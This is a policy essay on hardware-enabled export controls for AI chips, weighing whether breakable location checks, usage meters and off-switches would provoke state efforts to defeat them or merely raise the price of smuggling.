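# Whether breakable chip controls provoke concentrated state efforts to defeat them

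## What chip controls do and who might try to break them

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. A chip control is a mechanism in or attached to such a chip that reports on its location or use, or limits its use. Suppose a country requires a control in every AI chip it exports, and a rival state has several thousand of those chips in its laboratories. The rival's engineers can open the chips, run them under any conditions they like and ruin as many as they can spare. They may well find a way round the control. Before imposing the requirement, a government would want to know whether it would prompt this effort or whether the engineers were already working on the same kind of hardware.

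### Why governments control AI chips

A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI has few options other than controlling chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can cross borders undetected. Chips are physical goods, and a few companies, most of them in the United States and allied countries, design and make nearly all of the best ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls hardware a promising lever for this reason. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added further restrictions in October 2023. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips is still in place, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

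In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule aimed at ways round the ban. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, and for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

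Rules like these depend on someone being able to tell where a chip is and who is using it after it is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the restrictions of 2022 and 2023 provide no way to do this. Chip controls would provide one. US senators are considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make chip tracking mandatory, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

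Chip controls built on the chip's own security features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs, in the policy literature. Similar mechanisms are already in commercial use. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), one blocks unauthorised applications on the iPhone, and another lets Google verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

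### The security features underneath

Firmware is the software a manufacturer stores on a device to run its components, beneath any program the owner installs. An owner who could freely replace the firmware could remove any control written into it. Chipmakers guard against this with a root of trust, a small component fixed at manufacture that every later check on the chip depends on. In Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the root of trust uses keys that the factory fuses into the silicon. The chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature each time it starts.

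Such signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered, but cannot sign with it. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for running programs that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change.

Chipmakers designed these features mainly to protect the people who use chips. With a chip control, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker, with the chip in hand and plenty of time. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) acknowledges that commercial versions of these features do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

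Chips vary in how well they withstand such an attacker. Interference with a tamper-evident chip leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but the chip does nothing to prevent it. A tamper-resistant chip makes interference difficult, which O'Gara and colleagues define as raising the cost beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to defeat. Some designs also respond to tampering, for instance by deleting the chip's keys when somebody opens its enclosure.

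### Location verification

Location verification checks where a chip is. It can't rely on the chip reporting its own satellite position, because satellite signals reach data centres poorly and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions one demonstration of GPS fakery that cost about $200. The institute prefers a method based on how long signals take to travel.

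Each chip holds its own private key, and a registry holds the matching public key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh message. The chip signs it and returns it. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

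D = 200 × T

Here T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. Repeating the measurement from several landmarks gives a circle around each, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

In an IAPS example that uses real network timings, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way signal time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and cannot plausibly be in China. If the company has instead resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time is 24.24 milliseconds and the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka, a range that includes Japan as well as much of China. A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark. Because a slow reply proves very little, the regulator has to decide whether to treat every chip that replies slowly as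 suspect.

An owner who delays replies only widens the circle in which the chip could be. A reply that arrives faster than the regulator expects is more dangerous, because it makes the chip look closer than it is. IAPS thinks a capable attacker could achieve this with better connections than the public internet offers. It estimates that one short link across a border, from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A regulator could rule this out by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because no connection can be faster. But the circles would then be so wide that chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail the test, perhaps more than half the time on the institute's rough estimate. The Tokyo chip's circle, for example, would grow to about 1,400 kilometres, enough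 to reach north-eastern China.

IAPS expects that a few dozen landmarks would cover the world and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips. But the timing is only evidence of a chip's location if the private key stays inside that chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with physical access might be able to extract the key, and propose identifying each chip by distinctive features of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

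### Usage metering

A meter records how much work a chip has done. Regulators care about this because some rules depend on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari notes that regulators currently rely on developers' own figures.

With a meter, the chip itself would produce the figure, using a counter that tallies activity such as arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy use, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. A protected part of the chip reads the counter and signs the reading with the chip's private key. The verifier checks the signature and adds the reading to those from other chips. The counter must keep its value when the power is off and must only go up, or an owner could wipe the record between jobs.

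The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. Nvidia included them for debugging and performance tuning, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset such counters at will. Ansari judges that adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter chips but the least secure against a hostile owner. Even an accurate count from one chip reveals little about a training run that used thousands, so the verifier also needs to know which chips worked together and whether the owner has left any out. Ansari lists metering among the mechanisms that still need research. CNAS estimated that the wider hardening of AI chips it proposes would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

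### Off-switches

An off-switch stops a chip from working unless it keeps receiving valid authorisation. In the main designs, the authorisation runs out, so the regulator can disable the chip by declining to renew it, without sending a shutdown signal.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a version they call offline licensing. A licence is a small digital file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. The regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, signs the file with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key in memory that the owner should not be able to rewrite, and uses it to reject counterfeits. It then checks that the device number in the licence matches its own, so that the licence works on only one chip. It also compares the licence's serial number with the last one it accepted, so that nobody can use an old licence twice. If the licence passes these checks, the chip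 runs and a meter counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip shuts down or slows. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which performance drops to 1%. Intel already sells a similar product, On Demand, which unlocks certain chip functions for customers who buy a licence.

Another design, proposed by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. The second processor would block the chip unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the keys. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small authorisation checks across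 the chip itself.

A regulator can also combine the controls. In what IAPS calls region locking, a chip stops working or loses some functions if its location cannot be verified. This ties a severe penalty to an inexpensive check, so an attacker who defeats the check also avoids the penalty.

### Who might attack, and how openly

Whether these controls are secure enough depends on who attacks them. Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their means. Commercial actors, who want to save on licence fees or avoid reporting, mostly look for flaws in software and in the rules for checking licences. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle counter these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also physically attack the hardware with equipment sold on the open market, but only on selected chips. Nation-states, the third tier, have access to semiconductor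 failure-analysis laboratories. Chipmakers use these laboratories to find out why a chip failed, but the same instruments can expose and alter the circuits of a working chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that some of these instruments are becoming cheaper.

Ansari thinks a control should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should ensure that an attack by a state leaves evidence. In Ansari's view, it does not have to withstand an attack in a state's laboratory. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. This suits a treaty, where each side admits the other's inspectors. It helps much less with the rival state that has thousands of chips, because that state has signed no treaty and has no reason to let anyone inspect its laboratories.

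Ansari also argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, since even a very capable state could not afford to probe or rework thousands of chips one at a time. That is probably right for attacks that engineers must repeat on every chip, but it does not address attacks where work on a few chips yields something that applies to the rest. A break is a working way to defeat a chip control, and a reusable break is one that works on many chips at little extra cost per chip once found. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain, in which a state plants a weakness in an entire production run, the more serious threat from states.

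Attackers differ in how much they mind being discovered, as well as in their means. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scheme from CNAS that accounts for both. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers such as US technology companies spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. Covert attackers, such as shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, will spend substantial sums but still need to stay hidden. Open attackers, such as rogue states or their intelligence agencies, will spend very significant sums and don't care whether they are discovered. The examples are from IAPS.

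A state with advanced laboratories may attack chip controls covertly or openly, depending on what it would lose if discovered. A government that still buys chips through intermediaries in third countries could lose that supply if an attack were exposed. Once the supply has stopped and the chips are already in the country, discovery does the government much less harm, and evidence of tampering loses most of its deterrent effect. Even then, IAPS expects a control to have some effect, because an open attacker has to build a workaround, keep it working and accept that an occasional mistake may expose its smuggling network.

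Specialists draw opposite conclusions from this. The provocation claim is that mandating a breakable control causes a state to make a concentrated effort to defeat it, which the state would not otherwise do. On this view, the mandate gives the state's intelligence services and laboratories a common target, and once they have a reusable break, they can share it with everyone who holds the chips.

The price claim is that states already invest in breaking hardware and a control only raises the cost of evasion. If so, a control can be worth having even if a determined state eventually defeats it, provided that it makes diverted chips more expensive to use until then.

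## The case that a mandate creates a national effort to break it

According to the provocation claim, the control blocks computing power for advanced AI, which a rival state badly wants. Because the mandate applies to every exported chip, everyone it blocks faces the same control. Their government can attack it with intelligence services, laboratories and sample chips that no company could bring together. The break it finds on a few chips works on many more, and the government gives it to its companies and to friendly countries. The country that imposed the control can't reliably repair the flaw, because the chips are in its rival's hands.

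The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) made a large part of this case in an April essay. Rohlf argued that the prize for breaking the controls would attract unusual effort, that a single flaw could open every chip, and that repairs would be difficult. The essay does not make the rest of the argument, including the claim that the break would be shared.

### Rohlf's argument

The essay discusses two proposals from January 2024, one by CNAS and one by RAND. Both would require an AI chip to check for a signed licence before doing restricted work. Rohlf considers this much like digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games to prevent copying.

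A chipmaker could build the lock into the hardware or write it as firmware. A hardware lock is harder to defeat, but it costs more per chip, may use space that could hold processing cores, and is difficult to change later. Rohlf thinks a state that can obtain the chips in large quantities can usually carry out physical attacks on them. A firmware lock is cheaper and more flexible, but a state could probably extract the firmware and search it for flaws. Rohlf also expects states to target the source code on the systems where engineers write it, as well as the engineers' own devices.

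A defender should therefore assume that an adversary will find and exploit any flaw. Rohlf concludes that a control "must be near perfect to provide long term value." The essay's test is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips attacked. One cheap attack defeats every chip that shares a software flaw, but if each chip holds its own key and extracting it takes custom equipment, the attacker has to pay again for every chip. A control could pass this test even if a good laboratory could defeat any single chip, provided that doing so was very expensive.

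Some supporters of chip controls hold them to nearly as high a standard. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they are sure that no credible effort could break them. Otherwise, worries about who will release more powerful systems first would still dominate. CNAS likewise says on-chip controls are useful only insofar as they work reliably against adversaries actively trying to get round them.

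A later working paper, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), sets a less strict standard. It argues that a protective enclosure can deter tampering without being tamper-proof, if tampering is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip. The right standard probably depends on what the control is for. A government that has agreed to limit its own AI development needs to be confident that the other side isn't cheating, while one that wants to make smuggled chips less useful gains something even if some smugglers defeat the control.

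Rohlf adds that an adversary will use chips without the control unless every sufficiently powerful chip carries it. As long as uncontrolled chips are available, a state has less reason to attack the controlled ones, which weakens the provocation claim in the short run. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, once developed, would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. A concentrated effort might therefore start well after a mandate became law, although a state that expected the mandate could use the time to prepare.

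### The links that rest on inference

The least controversial step in the argument is that a state would be motivated to break a control. O'Gara and colleagues regard hardware controls as promising, but they say governments may be strongly motivated to tamper with chips because secretly evading the controls could bring significant economic or military advantages.

The scope of a mandate implies a common target, though no source here states this outright. The Chip Security Act text before the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the government one year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country. The mechanism must enable reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Because the text specifies what the mechanism must do, chipmakers might meet the requirement with different designs, and a rival would have to break each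 one separately. But few companies design the most advanced chips, so the number of targets would still be small.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives some support to the idea that a state can assemble resources a company can't. The main threat it considers is a secret $1 billion project by a non-state group, and it treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips as a harder case. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chip, may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already have extensive expertise and equipment. Sample chips would not be hard to find either, since a laboratory would need far fewer than one smuggler reportedly obtained. CNAS's working paper recounts that the smuggler reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

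None of this shows that a mandate would cause a state to combine its resources in a single project. The off-switch proposal's threat model describes expertise that the state already has, which fits the price claim at least as well.

The step in the argument with the least support is that the government would share the break widely with companies. Rohlf writes about "an adversary" and does not distinguish the government that finds a flaw from the companies that want to use it. A government that wanted a stronger AI industry would have a reason to share the break, but each additional company that used it would make the other side more likely to discover and fix the flaw. An intelligence service might prefer to keep the break for a few military data centres. The government is most likely to share it widely if it believes the other side can't repair the flaw.

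Rohlf expects repairs to be harder than for ordinary software, even where chips must go online for their licences, because the adversary will have the chips. To make owners accept repairs, CNAS sketches a design in which a hardened security module stops the chip from running unless its firmware is up to date. An expiring licence would have a similar effect.

Forced updates should work against a flaw outside the security module, provided the chipmaker learns of it. They would do little if the module itself were broken, because an owner who controls the module can also ignore the update requirement. A chipmaker also cannot use new firmware to change circuits already in the silicon. CNAS's answer therefore makes security depend on one component, which is easier to protect than a whole chip but becomes the natural place to attack.

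### The iPhone comparison

Supporters of controls can point to security hardware that has survived years of attack. CNAS's January report reviews the track record of similar technology. According to Rohlf, one of its examples is the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a security module that helps ensure the device runs only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Rohlf accepts that the module has largely held up in recent years.

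Rohlf replies that defeating an export control would do far more damage than jailbreaking an iPhone, which removes Apple's restrictions on what the phone can run. An adversary would therefore invest significantly more in breaking a chip control than anyone has invested in a jailbreak. If so, the Secure Enclave's record shows how well it resists the attackers it has had so far, and a chip control would face stronger ones.

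Rohlf gives no figures for either kind of effort, and jailbreaking understates the effort people will put into breaking into phones. Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) describes Operation Triangulation, a campaign whose attackers used four flaws unknown to Apple and needed no action from the phone's user. Phones evidently attract well-resourced attackers, which makes the Secure Enclave's record more impressive than the comparison with jailbreaking suggests. But these attackers did get past the phone's advanced hardware memory protections, which are separate from the Secure Enclave.

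Whether the device's owner wants the control to work may matter as much as the stakes. Most phone owners want their phones to be secure and will install Apple's updates, while the owner of a smuggled AI chip wants the control to fail. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the related argument that "find my phone" and remote wiping are no model for an off-switch in a chip, because they are optional software that the user controls.

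CNAS's December working paper, published eight months after Rohlf's essay, keeps the comparison and still calls the Secure Enclave highly reliable. It also accepts that existing mechanisms "must be significantly hardened" against well-resourced attackers. CNAS and Rohlf therefore agree that a phone's current protections would not be enough, but they differ on whether better engineering could keep up with the extra effort a state would make.

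### More effort, or worse than no control

The weak form of the provocation claim is that a mandate will increase efforts to break chips. The strong form is that these efforts, or another effect of the mandate, will leave the country that imposed it worse off than if it had done nothing.

Rohlf's claim that an imperfect control lacks long-term value supports only the weak form, because such a control could still have short-term value and need not do harm. Supporters of controls can easily accept the weak form, since the extra effort a control provokes is not by itself a reason to go without the control. The strong form requires that the mandate cause some loss that would not otherwise occur.

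If the United States relaxed its export limits because it relied on the control, and China then broke the control, China could end up with more usable chips than under a plain ban. CNAS's January report suggests giving chipmakers that install security features better access to export markets, which might include relaxing the US presumption of refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS would limit the danger by making each licence depend on the chip's security features and by testing the mechanisms in easier settings before relying on them in harder ones. These steps protect against flaws the testers find, but not against a break that a state keeps secret.

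A mandate could also make everyone else's chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticises the Chip Security Act, points out that American and allied customers would buy the same chips. An adversary who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or disrupt or disable them. Older chips might keep their flaws even after the rules changed. The group cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a serious design flaw within about a year.

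In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, also expects a tracking system to become a security weakness immediately. Hoefer adds that it would burden law-abiding American companies while doing little to stop established smuggling networks. NVIDIA calls built-in off-switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding a mandate, and Newsroom America has reported that the company privately told a lawmaker chip tracking was feasible.

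These critics describe weaknesses that any attacker could exploit, whether or not the mandate had prompted a national effort, and they do not claim that it would prompt one. But the two arguments reinforce each other, because a state team that studied a control closely to free its own chips would be well placed to find flaws that also worked against American ones.

How much damage such a flaw could do depends on the control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. It says that signal timing could locate a chip to within about 50 miles and would need only a software update. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft bill also tells the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms do not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. An attacker who defeated a timing check could fake a chip's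 location but could not use the check to turn the chip off. The critics' worst case, in which an enemy shuts down hospitals or military systems, requires an off-switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that the Senate bill could lead to one, because it would have officials study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips.

A mandate might also drive customers away from American companies. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece by the industry group ITI in Dataquest, argues that required tracking would give the impression that government control over American AI technology is deepening, and would push foreign buyers towards alternatives. Buyers might leave for this reason even if nobody could break the control.

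*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, by Vipra, comes closest to the strong form of the argument. Vipra thinks American restrictions encourage China to develop its own advanced chips, and that this incentive grows with the value of AI. Once China has its own chips, controls on American ones no longer constrain it. In Vipra's view, the controls would still do lasting harm by making governments more able to monitor people and companies, and corporations more able to decide how customers use their hardware.

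In Vipra's argument, however, the national effort goes into replacing the chips, so it would occur even if the controls could not be broken. Export bans already give China most of its incentive to replace the chips. Rohlf mentions that China had signalled plans for at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024 alone, when no chip control was in force. If the United States relaxed its bans for chips that carried controls, China might have less reason to replace them, though Vipra would presumably answer that it is unwise to depend on a chip under foreign control.

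### The danger of deploying too early

Some specialists who take chip controls seriously worry about timing. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, warns against deploying them prematurely. CNAS cautions in its working paper that rushed mechanisms may force a choice between security and usability. Its examples are government backdoors that make chips harder to sell, and mechanisms that customers like but adversaries can tamper with. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejects blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." The association represents companies that would have to comply, but its complaint about testing is close to CNAS's caution.

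*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described the evidence that tamper protection works in practice as limited. It also identified a difficulty specific to AI chips. They need powerful cooling and very fast connections to one another, and both have to pass through any sealed enclosure.

The one-year deadline in the Chip Security Act text is therefore demanding for some controls and reasonable for others. Even CNAS's shortest estimate for hardening the hardware is longer than a year. Location verification by signal timing could be ready much sooner, and CNAS's working paper treats it as something the United States could implement immediately. But a quick version would rely on the keys chips already hold, which Tee and Happel see as a weakness.

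CNAS proposes introducing controls in stages. Early versions would be firmware, added as an extra precaution to chips already bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and then hardware that needs fewer inspections. A public prize would reward people who found vulnerabilities in today's chips. Early deployment does little harm as long as nobody relaxes other restrictions because of it. But if the provocation claim is right, each weak version would give a rival's engineers practice at defeating the next.

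CNAS also suggests that governments could mandate the security features now and leave them unused until they are needed. A dormant control blocks nobody, so a rival has little reason to hurry, but it also has years to study the chips. If the rival found a way to break the control in that time and kept it secret, the government that mandated it might find out only after switching the control on.

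## The case that controls only change the price of evasion

Supporters of the price claim argue that major powers already employ people to break hardware, so a new chip control gives those people another task. A rival state's motive also predates any chip control. The United States began restricting chip exports in 2022, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) finds that China has since acquired restricted chips in a sustained and adaptive way. If the attackers and the motive already exist, supporters say, governments should judge a control by how much it adds to the cost of obtaining or using the next diverted chip.

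Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that a mechanism attackers can evade is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) likewise argues that even an insecure location check could give investigators an early signal, help them act faster and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. The article concedes that, given the stakes, the difficulty of extracting a chip's secret key may not deter a motivated attacker.

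Both works defend the standard and largely assume that the claims about existing state programmes are true. They also concern a different kind of control. Rohlf criticised licences that a chip would require before doing restricted work. Avellar writes about checks that detect violations and says they cannot enforce compliance on their own. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* likewise notes that the bill does not require geofencing, which would limit a chip's functions outside a permitted area.

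Part of the disagreement is therefore only apparent. A smuggled chip whose control just reports its location still works when the report is missing, so its new owner has no urgent need to defeat the control. Someone could consistently believe that a location check would provoke little extra effort and an off-switch a great deal.

### What evasion costs

Evading today's export rules is cheap. CNAS says that a smuggler can typically set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators may then need years to uncover its business and add it to the official blacklist. At $3,000, a shell company that bought the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have cost $1.25 per chip. AI Frontiers mentions another case in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, or roughly $37,500 each, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Smugglers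 also pay for such things as shipping and middlemen, but getting past the blacklist adds almost nothing to the cost of each chip.

A smuggler could let a location check fail. The chips would keep working, but the regulator would learn which buyer's chips had gone missing, perhaps within days, so the shell company that bought them would become useless much sooner. Replacing it would cost only another few thousand dollars, although chip sellers might become more careful about new customers.

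The smuggler could instead try to fake the chips' location. IAPS estimated that a short private link across a border would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. If one such link could serve all 2,400 chips, it would cost about $3 to $49 per chip each month. Even the higher figure comes to $585 a year, less than 2% of the price of a $37,500 chip. Engineers' time would add to the cost, but a buyer already paying tens of thousands of dollars per chip would probably pay it.

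The risk of getting caught could matter much more. For each chip, the expected cost of evasion is roughly

c + p × L

where c is what the smuggler spends on evasion, p is the chance that the authorities catch the smuggler, and L is the smuggler's loss per chip if they do. Suppose L is $20,000, counting seized stock, frozen payments and legal trouble. If a location check raised p from 5% to 30%, the expected loss would rise from $1,000 to $6,000 per chip. These numbers are invented, but they show how a check that is cheap to evade could still be expensive for smugglers who evade it badly or don't try.

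This works only if somebody acts on the alerts. If nobody investigates, L is close to zero, and a higher chance of detection makes little difference. Avellar reports that as of July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was struggling to carry out its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration had requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this would not fully close the gap.

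The government's costs also matter. IAPS estimated that a signal-timing system would cost under $1 million over several years, about the price of 27 of the chips that went to Russia. At that cost, the system could be worthwhile even if it prevented little smuggling. But the estimate leaves out the investigations that alerts would trigger, which could easily cost more than the system.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

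*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines these trade-offs. Feldgoise explained the findings to a colleague, Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and the signal-timing method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

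CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. It recommends that the bureau initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

CSET's security criterion is stricter than the price claim requires. A video inspection raises the price of evasion at least a little, because faking one costs a smuggler something. Avellar therefore keeps it as a cheaper alternative to a visit, while warning that a smuggler could stage the video or generate it with AI. CSET's stricter approach seems sensible, because a regulator who trusts a faked result may stop looking for the chips. The effect of a control depends on how officials respond when an attacker passes the check, as well as on how much cost it adds.

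The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This ranking is a strong result because it held across all the conditions the researchers tried, but it would be less secure if every scenario shared a mistaken assumption. Running more scenarios would not reveal such a mistake.

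The result is intuitive because an inspector has to travel to each site, while a server can send another message at almost no cost. CSET still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Nvidia has adopted a similar combination. It now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software and will send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

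Detecting a diverted chip is different from preventing its diversion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location verification would generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend resources evading it. Having to spend those resources could deter some smuggling, but exactly how much is "unknowable." The simulation therefore helps a government choose between two ways of finding chips, but it does not show how many fewer chips would reach China.

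Nobody knows how much chip smuggling already occurs. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling remains hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% does. A location check would also change what investigators can detect, so the number of known cases might rise after its introduction even if smugglers were moving fewer chips.

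Feldgoise also acknowledges that signal timing has serious limitations. In the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, Mark Dalton, a critic of the Chip Security Act, highlights several points from CSET's report. Some chips covered by export controls lack the trusted execution environment that the system would use to prove a chip's identity. A chip can also go offline for innocent reasons, and the regulator cannot immediately tell an offline chip from a smuggled one. CSET's figure for the number of landmark servers ranges from 39 to 500, so the size of the network is also uncertain.

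CSET considered putting the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. Software would be the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware would be the most secure, but could not cover chips that customers already own. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, and Dalton objects that this is merely the least bad choice. If controls only change the price of evasion, the least bad choice is reasonable, provided it is better than doing nothing. But Rohlf expects a state to extract this kind of control and search it for flaws. CSET's recommendation is therefore easier to justify as a way to stop smugglers than as a way to stop a national laboratory.

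Dalton's more serious objection is that the system could harm honest customers. Chipmakers designed the trusted execution environment to protect customers' data, and Dalton argues that giving it a new network connection would expose it to attack. The landmark servers would be another target. If Dalton is right, a comparison of detected chips per dollar is unlikely to capture this harm. R Street Institute also complains that little work exists on the trade-offs of such a system, let alone its unintended consequences. If the controls provoked a national effort to defeat them, that would be one such consequence.

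### Different standards for different attackers

Ansari's standard makes the price claim more precise by requiring that evasion cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and that an attack by a state leave evidence. The first requirement is harder to meet for export controls than for domestic licensing, where compliance might mean paying a fee and filing a report, and evasion would only have to cost more than that. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy a chip can comply only by going without it, so evasion stays attractive unless the full cost of buying, smuggling and running the chip exceeds what the chip is worth to the company. A control that adds a few hundred dollars to the cost of a chip worth tens of thousands would rarely raise the cost that far, although it might make some marginal deals unprofitable.

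Ansari lists three ways to find evidence of an attack by a state: inspecting the chip, cutting it open to examine its layers, and spotting inconsistencies in a registry. The first two require access to the chip. A registry, which would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, could reveal a problem from a distance. If 2,400 chips registered in Malaysia all stopped responding, the regulator would have good reason to investigate, but the registry would not show whether somebody had broken the control or just unplugged the chips.

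Today's chips are too weakly protected against physical attack to meet even this modest standard. CNAS says that the defences a control needs depend on where it will be used. A check on chips could be adequate in a friendly country's data centre but much too weak in a rival's laboratory.

A simpler control may be harder to defeat, because designers can examine it more thoroughly and attackers have fewer places to look for mistakes. By this reasoning, a location check has an advantage over an off-switch. The check mainly has to protect a key and sign messages, while an off-switch must also check that licences are valid, track how much work the chip has done and stop the chip reliably.

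But a simple mechanism can also be too small to hold adequate defences. The proposal for off-switches scattered across a chip uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of it. Ansari thinks even this allowance looks tight once designers add the protections that smartcards and payment terminals have needed. Putting the control in one sealed enclosure leaves more room for defences but concentrates the risk in one place. Designers therefore have to weigh making a mechanism easy to check against giving it enough protection to survive interference.

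### Whether total effort stays the same

Controls could raise the price of evasion and still provoke a concentrated state effort to defeat them. Feldgoise says location verification works by making smugglers spend resources on defeating it, so causing some extra effort is part of its purpose. The remaining dispute is over how large that effort would be, and whether a state would organise it or leave it to smugglers.

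Raising the price of evasion does not necessarily reduce the total effort put into it. Suppose buyers obtain 1,000 smuggled chips a month and spend $100 per chip on evasion, for a total of $100,000. A control then raises that cost to $300 per chip. If buyers cut their purchases to 200 chips, total spending on evasion falls to $60,000. If they want the chips enough to keep buying 800, it rises to $240,000. The control reduces smuggling in both cases, but in the second it also more than doubles spending on evasion.

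The second case seems closer to the market for AI chips, at least while the added cost is small compared with the chip's price. That money could also attract people who look for better ways around the control. The more a control adds to the cost of each chip, the more a state could save by paying once for a reusable break. A control that succeeds in raising the price of evasion therefore strengthens the incentive that worries Rohlf.

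A control could provoke a concentrated effort to defeat it even in a state that already has a programme for attacking hardware. The government might move its specialists from other targets to AI chips without increasing its spending or total effort. The country that imposed the control might even count this as a benefit, if the specialists had previously been attacking its military equipment. To test the provocation claim, a researcher would need to know what the specialists were working on before and after the mandate, as well as how much the state spent on them.

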